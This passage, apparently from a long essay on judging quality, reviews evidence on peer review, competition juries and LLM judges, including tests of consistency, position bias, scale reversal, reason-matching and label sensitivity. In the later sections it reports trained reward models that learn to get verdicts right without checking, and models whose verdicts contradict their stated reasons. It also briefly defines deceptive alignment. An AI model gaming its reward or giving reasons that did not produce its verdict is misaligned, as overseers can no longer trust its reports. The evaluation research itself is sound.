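His other results are stronger evidence that chance matters. A paper with an average of about 0.8 has roughly an even chance of acceptance when editors send everything out for review. By the formula, readers as a whole like that paper better than about 93% of the others, so a journal that accepts a tenth of its submissions should accept it. Journals also accept some weak papers. Under majority voting by reviewers, 11.7% of accepted papers average below 0.65, outside the best-liked quarter. That figure falls to 5.6% when the editor averages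 the opinions, and to 1.4% if the editor also first rejects every paper he thinks is worse than the median.

Reviewers in all the systems Esarey compares do exactly what the rules require, so the differences come from the rules, and some rules that look sound are much less adequate than others. But Esarey defines quality as what readers think on average, so his readers cannot be collectively wrong. When he raises the correlation between their opinions from 0.5 to 0.75, the average quality of published papers rises from about 0.8 to 0.88, and it would rise in the same way if the readers had merely come to share a prejudice.

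### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistency does not imply correctness. Two committees that each accepted the papers with the most references would agree almost perfectly but choose badly. They add that if a procedure is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

They therefore compared the 2014 scores with a measure from outside the review process, the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They used the logarithm of the citation count because a few papers are cited far more than the rest. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations, but the correlation was only 0.22. Among accepted papers, it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the reviewers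 were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers may be a statistical effect. Nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Including the 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace might also have changed the figure for rejected papers. Analysing the two groups separately was still sensible. Appearing at the conference probably brings a paper extra citations, so a combined analysis would have made the reviewers look more accurate than they were.

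Citations are also a poor measure of some things reviewers are supposed to judge. They don't show whether a proof is correct or whether a company uses the method, and a dull but rigorous paper may attract few of them. The conference asked reviewers to rate likely impact separately from quality, and the impact ratings did predict citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite.

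One recommendation is for reviewers to score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and for the conference to combine the scores by an agreed formula. This would stop reviewers from applying their own weights, but the combined scores would probably conflict at times with their overall judgements, as Sadler found with university markers' grades.

### The order of playing

In the finals of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, twelve pianists play over six evenings. The organisers draw the order by lot before the competition begins, so playing late has nothing to do with talent. If late players still tend to finish higher, the ranking depends partly on something other than how good the pianists are, and researchers can find this out without knowing who the best pianist was.

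*Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) gives the results of the eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first three evenings took 16 of the 44 top-four places, and those who played on the last three took 28, so a pianist's chance of finishing in the top four was 24% in the first half of the week and 42% in the second. If order made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear in roughly one in twenty sets of eleven competitions, so the figures alone are not conclusive. But *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) also reports an advantage for the second player of each evening. The effect of order is much weaker in the violin competition.

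The judges have to enter their grades at the end of each evening and can't revise them, which might lead them to hold back high marks early in the week. However, Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* reports that the researcher Bruine de Bruin found similar effects in contests whether judges decided after each competitor or at the end. She suggests that people may perform better when they follow others. If so, the judges could grade every performance correctly, but a competition meant to find the best pianist would still favour those who drew a late evening.

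Ginsburgh and Weyers go too far when they say that the finalists seem to be randomly ranked. A purely random ranking would be unrelated to playing order as well as to talent, and talent could still have a large effect even if playing order has one too. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion*, a study prompted by the Brussels results, argues that experts at least judge the quality of cultural works better than the general public does.

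The draw also lets researchers test whether later success is a good stand-in for quality. Pianists with high ranks go on to better careers, but the cause could be their talent or the prize. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) separates the two by using the draw, which affects rank but not talent. If pianists who owe a higher rank to a lucky draw also do better afterwards, the rank itself must have helped them. An earlier version of the study, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores do help later careers. A jury that chose the wrong winner could therefore cite her later success as proof that it chose correctly, even though its prize had contributed to that success.

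Ginsburgh and Weyers measure the quality of films and novels by their later reputation. For films, they count how many of 15 lists of the greatest films include each Oscar winner and nominee. The winner of the award for best film appears on more lists than any other nominee in 26 of 66 years, ties for the most in nine, and is beaten in 31. Most years had five nominees, so a random draw would have found the best one only about a fifth of the time. Ginsburgh and Weyers still take the 31 years as a sign that picking a single winner tells the public little. The judges of the Booker Prize for fiction did worse by a similar measure, the number of later editions. Between 1969 and 1981, the winning novel beat all its shortlisted rivals in only three of thirteen years, about as often as a random draw from the shortlist would have. Publicity from a prize may itself lead to more listings and editions,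 which would make both sets of judges look better than they were.

### Giving reasons for liking jam

Organisers often ask judges to give reasons, partly hoping this will make them think harder. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether giving reasons brings people's verdicts closer to those of experts. They compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with trained tasters' ratings. Some of the students first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams.

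The experts' ratings came from the American magazine Consumer Reports, which had used seven trained tasters to rank 45 jams. According to JoVE, a journal that publishes experiments on video, the researchers bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, so the differences in quality were supposed to be large. Students who did not analyse their reasons had preferences close to the experts' ratings, while those who did agreed with the experts much less. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers suggested that introspection made the students concentrate on features that were easy to notice but largely irrelevant. For example, a student might write that a jam is chunky and then talk herself into disliking it.

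A further experiment compared 243 students' choices of college courses with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, much as a judge works through a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. A step that makes a procedure look more careful can therefore make the resulting judgements worse.

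These experiments again use somebody's judgement as the stand-in for quality. A student who prefers the jam that experts ranked 24th may be wrong about which jam is better made, but arguably not about what she likes. The result may also not apply to expert panels. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) think that giving reasons is most likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about what they are judging. An experienced taster who has words for what she notices may lose nothing by writing down her reasons. Before dropping written reasons, an organiser would want to see the effect in a larger group of experienced judges and would need to weigh it against what entrants gain from an explanation.

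### What panelists count as fair

Outside researchers who test panels may have a different idea of proper procedure from the panelists. For *Fairness as Appropriateness* (2009), Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow conducted 81 interviews about twelve panels that awarded fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. Most were with panelists, and the rest with the officials and chairs who ran the panels. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and usually took place within days of the final meeting.

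The panelists came from disciplines that disagree about what good research is. Some scholars think theories should be tested against evidence by methods that anyone could apply. Others think researchers should explain how their own identity and politics have shaped their theories. The panelists described fairness as judging each proposal by the standards of its own field rather than by general criteria. Mallard and colleagues call this *cognitive contextualization*. On this view, a political scientist who prefers statistics should not mark down an anthropologist's plan to live in one village for a year for having too small a sample.

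An auditor who expects one set of criteria for all proposals would record a departure from procedure whenever a panelist changed standards between fields. But the panelists would say that a colleague who refused to change standards was being unfair. The auditor therefore has to find out which rule the panel was supposed to follow before checking whether it did. The panelists' rule also makes accuracy harder to define, because ranking an anthropologist's proposal against an economist's requires a meaning of "the best proposal" that applies across fields.

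Almost all the panelists thought that their deliberations had been fair and that their panel had been able to identify the best proposals. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they had just spent days reaching those decisions and no second panel had looked at the same proposals. Most of the NeurIPS chairs who saw another committee reach the opposite verdict were not persuaded that they had been wrong. The interviews are better evidence of what the panelists believed the rules were, although the researchers watched only three panels and relied on the panelists' memories for the others.

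### Filtering and ranking

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), a draft chapter by the economist Kevin Boudreau for the National Bureau of Economic Research, analyses 52 published studies that tested changes to peer review in working journals, conferences and funding agencies. He finds that the evidence does not support critics who conclude from results like those above that peer review is highly ineffective. In his account, it is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking the better work.

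Boudreau gives two reasons to expect disagreement even from a well-run panel. Reviewers have to judge new work by existing knowledge, before anyone can observe how important a result will turn out to be. They also specialise, so a statistician and a biologist may reach different verdicts on the same paper because each notices something real that the other misses. Such disagreement is useful information, and training reviewers to avoid it would make their verdicts more consistent but might make them less accurate. But he also points out that the experiments do not measure true scientific quality. Neither his defence of peer review nor the case against it can therefore establish how often it is right.

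The NeurIPS results fit his distinction between filtering and ranking. For the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how often one committee would have rejected a paper that the other accepted if the conference had been more or less selective. The strictest case in the table counts only papers that a committee chose for a talk or special mention.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Expected from random decisions |
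|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the actual acceptance rate, the committees disagreed about a third less than they would have if they had chosen at random. For the papers selected for top honours, they disagreed only 8% less. One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with three papers in common. The same procedure can therefore be adequate for rejecting weak papers but not for identifying the very best. This and the weak link between scores and citations among accepted papers are the best-supported findings about adequacy in these studies, though the citation result needs the cautions already given.

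There is much less evidence on adherence, since almost nobody checked whether reviewers had read the whole paper or applied the criteria as written. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews sent in after the deadline were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous, which suggests that late reviewers were somewhat rushed. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were unsure which papers they were supposed to flag, so the disagreement may reflect a vague instruction more than a failure to follow it. Without a record of how reviewers worked, an evaluator can't tell whether a reviewer who missed an error in a proof skipped the proof or read it carefully and was misled.

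The studies show that many individual verdicts must be wrong, but they seldom show which ones, except where someone can point to a broken proof. A losing entrant therefore usually can't tell from them whether her own verdict was wrong. For example, a researcher whose paper NeurIPS rejected knows that a second committee would have accepted about one in seven rejected papers, but not whether it would have accepted hers.

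An organiser can still use these findings to decide how much to ask of a panel. Ginsburgh and Weyers propose that juries name five winners without ranking them. If a foundation's judges can find the ten best essays but cannot reliably rank them, the foundation could divide the prize money equally among the ten writers. If the prize is a single university place, the foundation could pay new judges to read the ten essays more closely, or draw lots among the ten writers and tell the entrants it had done so.

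## Testing whether an LLM judge follows its procedure

Organisers can rarely check how closely human judges followed the rules. They can't see what a judge attended to while reading, and a judge who marks an essay twice may remember the first mark. An LLM judge has no record of earlier runs unless someone supplies it, so a tester can run it thousands of times on the same essay or on versions with only one sentence changed.

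### From instructions to requirements

Suppose the foundation uses an LLM to judge its essay prize, giving it the rubric and telling it to give reasons and then marks. The foundation can't test whether the LLM follows an instruction like "apply the rubric carefully" until it works out what a judge that obeyed would do differently from one that didn't.

Some requirements concern only the form of the output. It should contain four marks, none above its maximum, that add up to the total. Any passage the judge quotes should appear in the essay. A short program can check all of this, and failures can be frequent. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for ten yes-or-no verdicts on each of 210 short answers. For 30 of the answers, the output did not contain ten readable verdicts.

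Other requirements concern how the output should change, or stay the same, when something else changes.

| Instruction | What an obedient judge would do | Does the test need human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the essay on its content | Give the same essay the same mark each time, and prefer the same essay whichever comes first | No |
| Apply the rubric | Change the mark when the essay stops meeting a criterion, but not when only the numbering of the scale changes | No, but people should check the altered essays |
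| Explain the mark | Name the merits and faults that experts named | Yes, the experts' written reasons |
| Decide for the reasons given | Reach the same verdict when something irrelevant to those reasons changes | No, but people should check that the change is irrelevant |

These tests concern only adherence, so none of them can show that the rubric is a good one.

### Running the judge twice

The simplest test is to submit the same essay twice with the same instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven LLM judges on five benchmarks (standard sets of test items). They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the models' choice of words, but only 64% to 98% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark, got exactly the same score both times. The lowest figure comes from a benchmark with a ten-point scale, on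 which exact agreement is harder than on the five-point scales of the other four.

A judge that often gives the same essay different scores is clearly at fault, but consistent scores are only weak evidence that it follows its procedure. A judge that gives every essay 3 out of 5 agrees with itself every time. One that ignores the essays and picks scores at random, with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, agrees with itself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

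If the judge compares two essays, the foundation can also swap their order. Kim and colleagues note that earlier researchers found position bias in LLM judges, meaning that a verdict can depend on which candidate comes first. Suppose the foundation runs 200 pairs in both orders. The judge picks the same essay both times in 160 pairs, whichever comes first in 32, and whichever comes second in 8. Its verdicts conflict on 40 pairs, and the 32 to 8 split suggests that it favours the first position. Unless some of those 40 pairs are truly tied, at least 40 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, by the same reasoning that applied to the two NeurIPS committees.

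Some of the 40 contradictions may have nothing to do with order. If running the pairs twice in the *same* order changes 5% of the verdicts, about ten of the 200 pairs would have changed anyway. The foundation needs both the same-order test and the swap test to measure the effect of order. It can then run every pair both ways and treat a contradiction as a tie, which removes the advantage of going first but requires twice as many judgements. The swap test doesn't detect biases unrelated to order, so a judge that always prefers the longer essay would pass it with no contradictions.

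### What a reliability coefficient describes

Running a judge twice also doubles the cost. Classical test theory offers several statistics that need only one run, but Zhu argues that evaluators can easily misunderstand what these statistics measure.

Zhu wrote ten-item checklists for 15 science questions and built answers that included some of the items and left out the rest. Zhu often replaced a missing item with a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every item without anyone having to label them. Among the 180 answers with readable output, Haiku was wrong on 85 of 1,800 verdicts, or 4.7%.

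One of the statistics is KR-20, a formula from 1937 for tests whose items are marked right or wrong. It is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others:

*KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / s²)*

Here *K* is the number of items, *p* is the share of answers credited with a given item, the sum runs over all items, and *s²* is the variance of the total marks. With ten items, each present in about 55% of answers, and a variance of about 4.67, the result is about 0.52. The formula has no term for the judge, so separating the judge's contribution would require data from other judges or other instructions.

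Zhu calculated KR-20 and two other statistics from Haiku's verdicts and again from the correct verdicts. In the bottom three rows of the table below, an answer passes if it has at least five of the ten items.

| | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass or fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1.000 |

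A scorer that makes no mistakes does no better than Haiku on the first statistic and worse on the next two. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of deciding correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often a decision based on them would match one based on the whole list. This estimate is useful for designing a checklist, but it doesn't measure how often the judge applied this one correctly.

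KR-20 can depend far more on the set of answers than on the judge. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed 4.7% error rate produced average KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. If every answer is about equally good, there is little real variation in quality to make scores on the items correlate.

Zhu points out that 0.522 and 0.523 are nearly equal partly by coincidence. If Haiku had made its mistakes independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but the mistakes clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the figure. The argument doesn't depend on the coincidence, because the judge and the test both contribute to the number in unknown proportions either way.

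Zhu concludes that supporting a claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a change in the instructions. Without labels, a tester could word the scoring instruction in several equivalent ways, keep the checklist and answers fixed, and see how much the verdicts vary. A foundation that uses only one wording can't tell how much its results depend on that wording. Zhu designed such a study but did not run it.

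### Changing the essay or the criterion

A consistent judge may be consistently ignoring the rubric. To find out, a tester needs cases in which the rubric requires a particular answer.

In a test using Zhu's checklists, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its mistakes were generous. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with saying that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, though the answer never mentions one. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so those are the lines to rewrite first. Real essays would probably be harder for Haiku to judge, because Zhu's answers repeat the checklist items word for word.

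*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when it should. The study used HealthBench, a set of about 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians wrote criteria for a good reply. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether a reply met one criterion.

They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. It predicted verdicts on replies from four models with 80% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%). This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are predictably hard to meet. For example, most replies will fail a criterion that asks for a particular drug and its exact starting dose.

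To rule out that explanation, Bagaria and colleagues changed the reply while keeping the conversation and the criterion fixed. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one reply meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. A judge applying the criterion should pass the first and fail the second.

| Verdicts on the two replies | Pairs | Share | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
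| Passed the good reply, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Failed the good reply, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge therefore passed 59% of the replies meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Its verdicts depended to some extent on the replies, but they were much closer to random than to a correct application of the criterion.

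Some of these failures may come from faulty pairs rather than from the judge. If Mistral-7B wrote a "violating" reply that met the criterion, the judge was right to pass it. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs but acknowledge that some faulty ones may remain. Even if a fifth of the pairs were faulty, a perfect judge would have given the expected pair of verdicts about 80% of the time. They also list a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, so chance may have changed some verdicts. Judging each reply twice would have shown how many. The result covers only one 7-billion-parameter judge, and much larger models may do better.

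A second experiment kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of replies from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from the model Llama. Most of the other replies failed under both versions (82.4% of all Gemma's replies and 64.7% of Llama's). This is weaker evidence against the judge than it appears, because a reply can properly fail two opposite criteria. If one criterion is "advises the patient to stop the medicine" and the reversed one is "advises the patient to continue it", a reply that doesn't mention the medicine meets neither. The test works only if every reply must meet exactly one of the two, as with "mentions the medicine" and "does not mention the medicine".

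A judge could also pass both experiments without applying the criterion being tested. A reply written to violate a criterion may be worse in other ways, such as being shorter or less clear, and a judge that responded only to those differences would still give the expected verdicts. A tester can reduce this risk by changing as little of the reply as possible. In the essay prize, the foundation could take one good essay, delete only the sentences that cite evidence, and check that the evidence mark falls while the clarity mark stays about the same.

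### Reversing the scale

Another way to test use of the rubric is to make a change that should *not* affect the verdict. A rubric might define 5 as excellent and 1 as very poor. Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and kept the criteria the same. A judge that follows the definitions should then give 1 to an essay that used to get 5. To compare the two scores, they converted the reversed one back:

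*converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score*

On a five-point scale this is 6 minus the reversed score, so a 2 on the reversed scale becomes a 4.

The judges sometimes changed their scores even when nothing else had changed, so Kim and colleagues subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two ordinary runs. On SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries, agreement fell from 97.7% to 80.8% for Gemma-4-31B, a drop of 16.9 percentage points, and from 86.2% to 81.9% for gpt-5.4, a drop of about 4. Without the subtraction, the two judges would have looked about equally good.

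Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and made no difference in the other. The drop was more than 2 percentage points in 30 combinations. The largest drop was Gemma's on the ten-point benchmark, from 95.6% to 62.3%. Larger models did not always do better; the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more agreement than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

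These changes can alter a judge's ranking of the systems it compares. On one benchmark, gpt-4o-mini's two rankings of the same systems had a correlation of only 0.29, and for two of the seven judges the top system changed with the direction of the scale.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when they judged consistency, meaning whether the source text supports the summary's claims, and most affected when they judged coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something outside the summary, but a few of their results don't fit this explanation.

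One objection is that hardly anyone uses a scale on which 1 is best, so a judge may get confused by the reversed rubric and still apply the normal one correctly. The audit can't rule this out, because it compares the scores from the two rubrics with each other and not with the correct score. But the confusion would itself be a failure to follow written instructions. People can use such a scale, as teachers do in German schools, where 1 is the best grade. The measure is also strict, because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5.

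A judge that gives every summary a 3 would pass without reading any of them, because the converted score is also 3 and agreement is perfect. A validity check therefore needs to test more than this kind of invariance, since a good judge's scores must also change when quality does.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each item in both directions and averaging the two scores. These averages were usually closer to human ratings or correct labels than scores from a single ordinary run, but any second run might help by averaging out random error. Across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, averaging one ordinary and one reversed run never clearly beat both averaging two ordinary runs and averaging two reversed runs. Reversing the direction is therefore more useful for testing a judge than for improving its scores.

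### Comparing the judge's reasons with people's

The tests so far compare verdicts. An LLM judge also gives reasons for its verdicts, so a tester can check whether it noticed what a competent person would notice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this, called *Rationale Consistency*, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Most of them work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

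The researchers started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better of two replies and wrote down why. They took 250 examples from each of four areas and had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, leaving out repetition and vague praise. They checked 93 of the results by hand and kept the examples with three to seven points. The LLM judge then had to list its own reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Every judge in the evaluation had to give the same number of reasons, such as five, so that none could score well by listing everything it could think of.

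Another language model compares the two lists. For each human point *i* and each of the judge's reasons *j*, it gives a match score *s* between 0 and 1. A full match has to identify the same fault or merit with the same key evidence, and a vague version of the point gets 0. A computer program then pairs the points and reasons to make the total match score as high as possible, using each point and each reason at most once. Without that limit, a judge could write "B follows the instructions better" and claim a match with several human points at once. If *S* is the best total for an example and *H* is its number of human points, then over *N* examples

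*Rationale Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S / H)*

In one example, the request was for short advertisements, of at most 100 characters, for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred reply B and made four points: reply A never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. o3's reasons covered every point except the hashtags, so it scored 75%. o3-mini's reasons were that B had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options clearly. It relied on that heading for the length without counting, and scored 0%.

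A test of accuracy would count both verdicts as correct. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. But across their benchmark, o3-mini chose the experts' preferred reply about as often as o3 did, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. They found a similar gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the 19 models they tested scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency.

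They call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually means that a model strategically behaves well during training while hiding other aims. These experiments don't test for that, and "careless" better describes o3-mini's answer.

The score is the share of the expert's points that the judge also found. A score of 0.4 means the judge found 40% of those points, not that 60% of its reasons were wrong. The judge gets no credit for a real fault that the expert overlooked, and a judge limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 71%. Two good human critics often notice different things, so a second expert's score would be a fairer target than 100%.

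The comparison between models is more reliable than the score. Replacing the model that matched the reasons hardly changed the results. On 207 creative-writing examples with points written by different people, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85). This is still the most expensive test here, because it needs people's reasons as well as their verdicts. Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can yet supply those reasons in people's place.

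### Rewarding the judge for its reasons

Wang and colleagues also used the measure to train generative reward models, which write reasons before a verdict. Developers commonly reward such a model only when its verdict matches the human one. They multiplied two rewards instead:

*reward = rationale reward × outcome reward*

The outcome reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The rationale reward is higher when the reasons that match human points come early in the list. For each matching reason, a program calculates what fraction of the reasons up to and including that one match. It then adds these fractions and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and only the judge's first and third reasons match, the rationale reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the first two matched instead,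 it would be (1/1 + 2/2) / 4, or 0.5.

They trained otherwise identical models with the outcome reward alone and with the product of both.

| Rationale Consistency | Before training | Outcome reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer3 examples | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative-writing examples | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while training with both rewards reduced it to almost zero. The two methods earned nearly the same outcome reward throughout, so the model trained on verdicts alone had apparently learned to get the verdict right without checking.

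Rewarding the reasons also improved verdicts on two other benchmarks for models that compare replies. For the larger of two models, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues then used each version of this model to train a policy. The policy from the version trained with both rewards scored 69% on creative writing, and the other policy scored 62%.

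Rationale Consistency on creative writing was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. Part of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what that dataset's experts tend to mention rather than from learning to judge carefully in general. However, the model's verdicts also improved on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which suggests that it learned more than what those experts tend to mention.

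When Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that conflicted with its own reasons. It could write what an expert would write and then choose the other reply. Good reasons on the page are therefore not enough to show how a model reached its verdict. (What a policy learns to exploit in a rubric is a separate problem.)

### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

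An LLM judge could list all of an expert's reasons and still, like Ingrid with her black cat, base its verdict on something else. Comparing its reasons with people's can't reveal this, because a good rationalisation would also match perfectly.

A tester can instead change something that shouldn't matter and that the judge's reasons don't mention. If the verdict changes, the stated reasons can't be the whole explanation for it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing the labels on summaries but not the summaries themselves.

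In the main experiments, one language model wrote two summaries of each document, differing only in wording. Two people each compared 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five LLM judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared the summaries in 1,000 pairs under four conditions. The first condition had no labels. In the second, the first summary was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. The third swapped those labels, and the fourth used official-looking badges that gave no information.

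The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the first summary when asked for a verdict and a brief explanation.

| Judge | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Empty badges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

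Gemma chose the second summary 460 times without labels and never with them. It wrote an explanation each time, but nothing it wrote about accuracy or style can account for those 460 changes, because the summaries' accuracy and style didn't change. Tapwal and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, but a change this large and all in one direction can't be chance.

The cause of the changes is less clear. After the labels were swapped, the judges still chose the first summary more often than they had without labels. If they simply preferred work labelled as a language model's, the swap should have moved them towards the second. Something about the labelled prompts besides the meaning of the labels therefore affected the verdicts.

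Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same, and reported differences of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, anything above 0.5 means that the vectors representing the two texts point in opposite directions. That is hard to believe of two comments on the same pair of summaries, so these figures deserve less weight than the verdicts.

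The researchers tried two ways of making the judges more careful. The first told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This worked well without labels. The judges called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties, compared with none when asked for a direct verdict. With labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and the judges chose the first summary in most cases. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, judges using the four criteria shifted towards it more than judges giving a direct verdict did. Working through the criteria seems to have given these small models more ways to justify a preference, much as Wilson and Schooler's students agreed less with the experts after analysing their reasons.

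In the second method, *proof before preference*, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and may not yet give a verdict. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone, without adding to them, and the scores decide the result. Without labels, the judges now called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, and the labels barely changed this. In a further test, they first judged with swapped labels and then learned the original ones. They changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% when they gave direct verdicts.

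This result is promising, but most of the pairs really were ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would look even more robust. The method also has to pick the better summary when one is clearly better. The notes could already be slanted if a label leads the judge to look harder for faults in one summary than in the other.

Tapwal and colleagues describe indifference to irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. A judge that ignores labels may still respond to an author's name or a confident tone, and nobody can test every cue. A tester can also check the judge's stated reason. If the judge's stated reason for a low argument mark is that the essay ignored the harbour strike, the foundation can insert a sound paragraph about the strike and submit the essay again. If the argument mark doesn't change, the omission probably wasn't why it was low.

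## Testing whether an LLM judge tracks quality

An LLM judge that follows its instructions but isn't allowed to look anything up will probably give the river-port history nearly full marks for evidence, as the human panel did. To find such mistakes, the foundation has to compare the judge's verdicts with a *reference standard*, which stands in for the essays' quality.

### Choosing a reference standard

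Some questions about an essay have answers that anyone can check, such as whether its shipping figures appear in the archive. A judge that accepts invented figures is wrong, whatever critics think. The record can also contain errors, as when an answer key gives 7 × 8 as 54. A bigger drawback is that checkable answers cover only part of quality, so a judge that catches every false date may still be poor at recognising a profound argument.

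A tester can also plant a difference in quality. If the foundation deletes the paragraph that supports an essay's main claim, it knows which version is better without having to decide how good either one is. But the test covers only the faults the tester thought to plant, and an edit may not do what the tester intended. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to lengthen scientific sentences without changing what they claimed, but the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim. For 31 of the first 46 sentences, most annotators said one version claimed more than the other.

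Experts can rate qualities that nobody can look up or plant in a text, and early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on their ratings. Researchers have not always collected or used these ratings carefully. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human ratings of computer-written text, which found vague instructions and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all. They also compared how different studies used SummEval, the set of rated summaries. The original raters saw five summaries at once and judged fluency as the quality of individual sentences, on a five-point scale. One later study gave its LLM judge a new definition and a three-point scale, and another gave no definition. These judges may disagree with the experts because they were asked a different question, even if they answered it well.

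Later outcomes, such as citations or sales, don't depend on anyone's opinion at the time of judging. But the studies of piano competitions found that a prize can itself bring success. Outcomes are also often missing for work the judge rejected. If the foundation publishes only the essays its judge liked, it will never learn how readers would have received the others. Outcomes can come too late to be useful, since citations took seven years to accumulate in the NeurIPS study and developers may replace a model within months.

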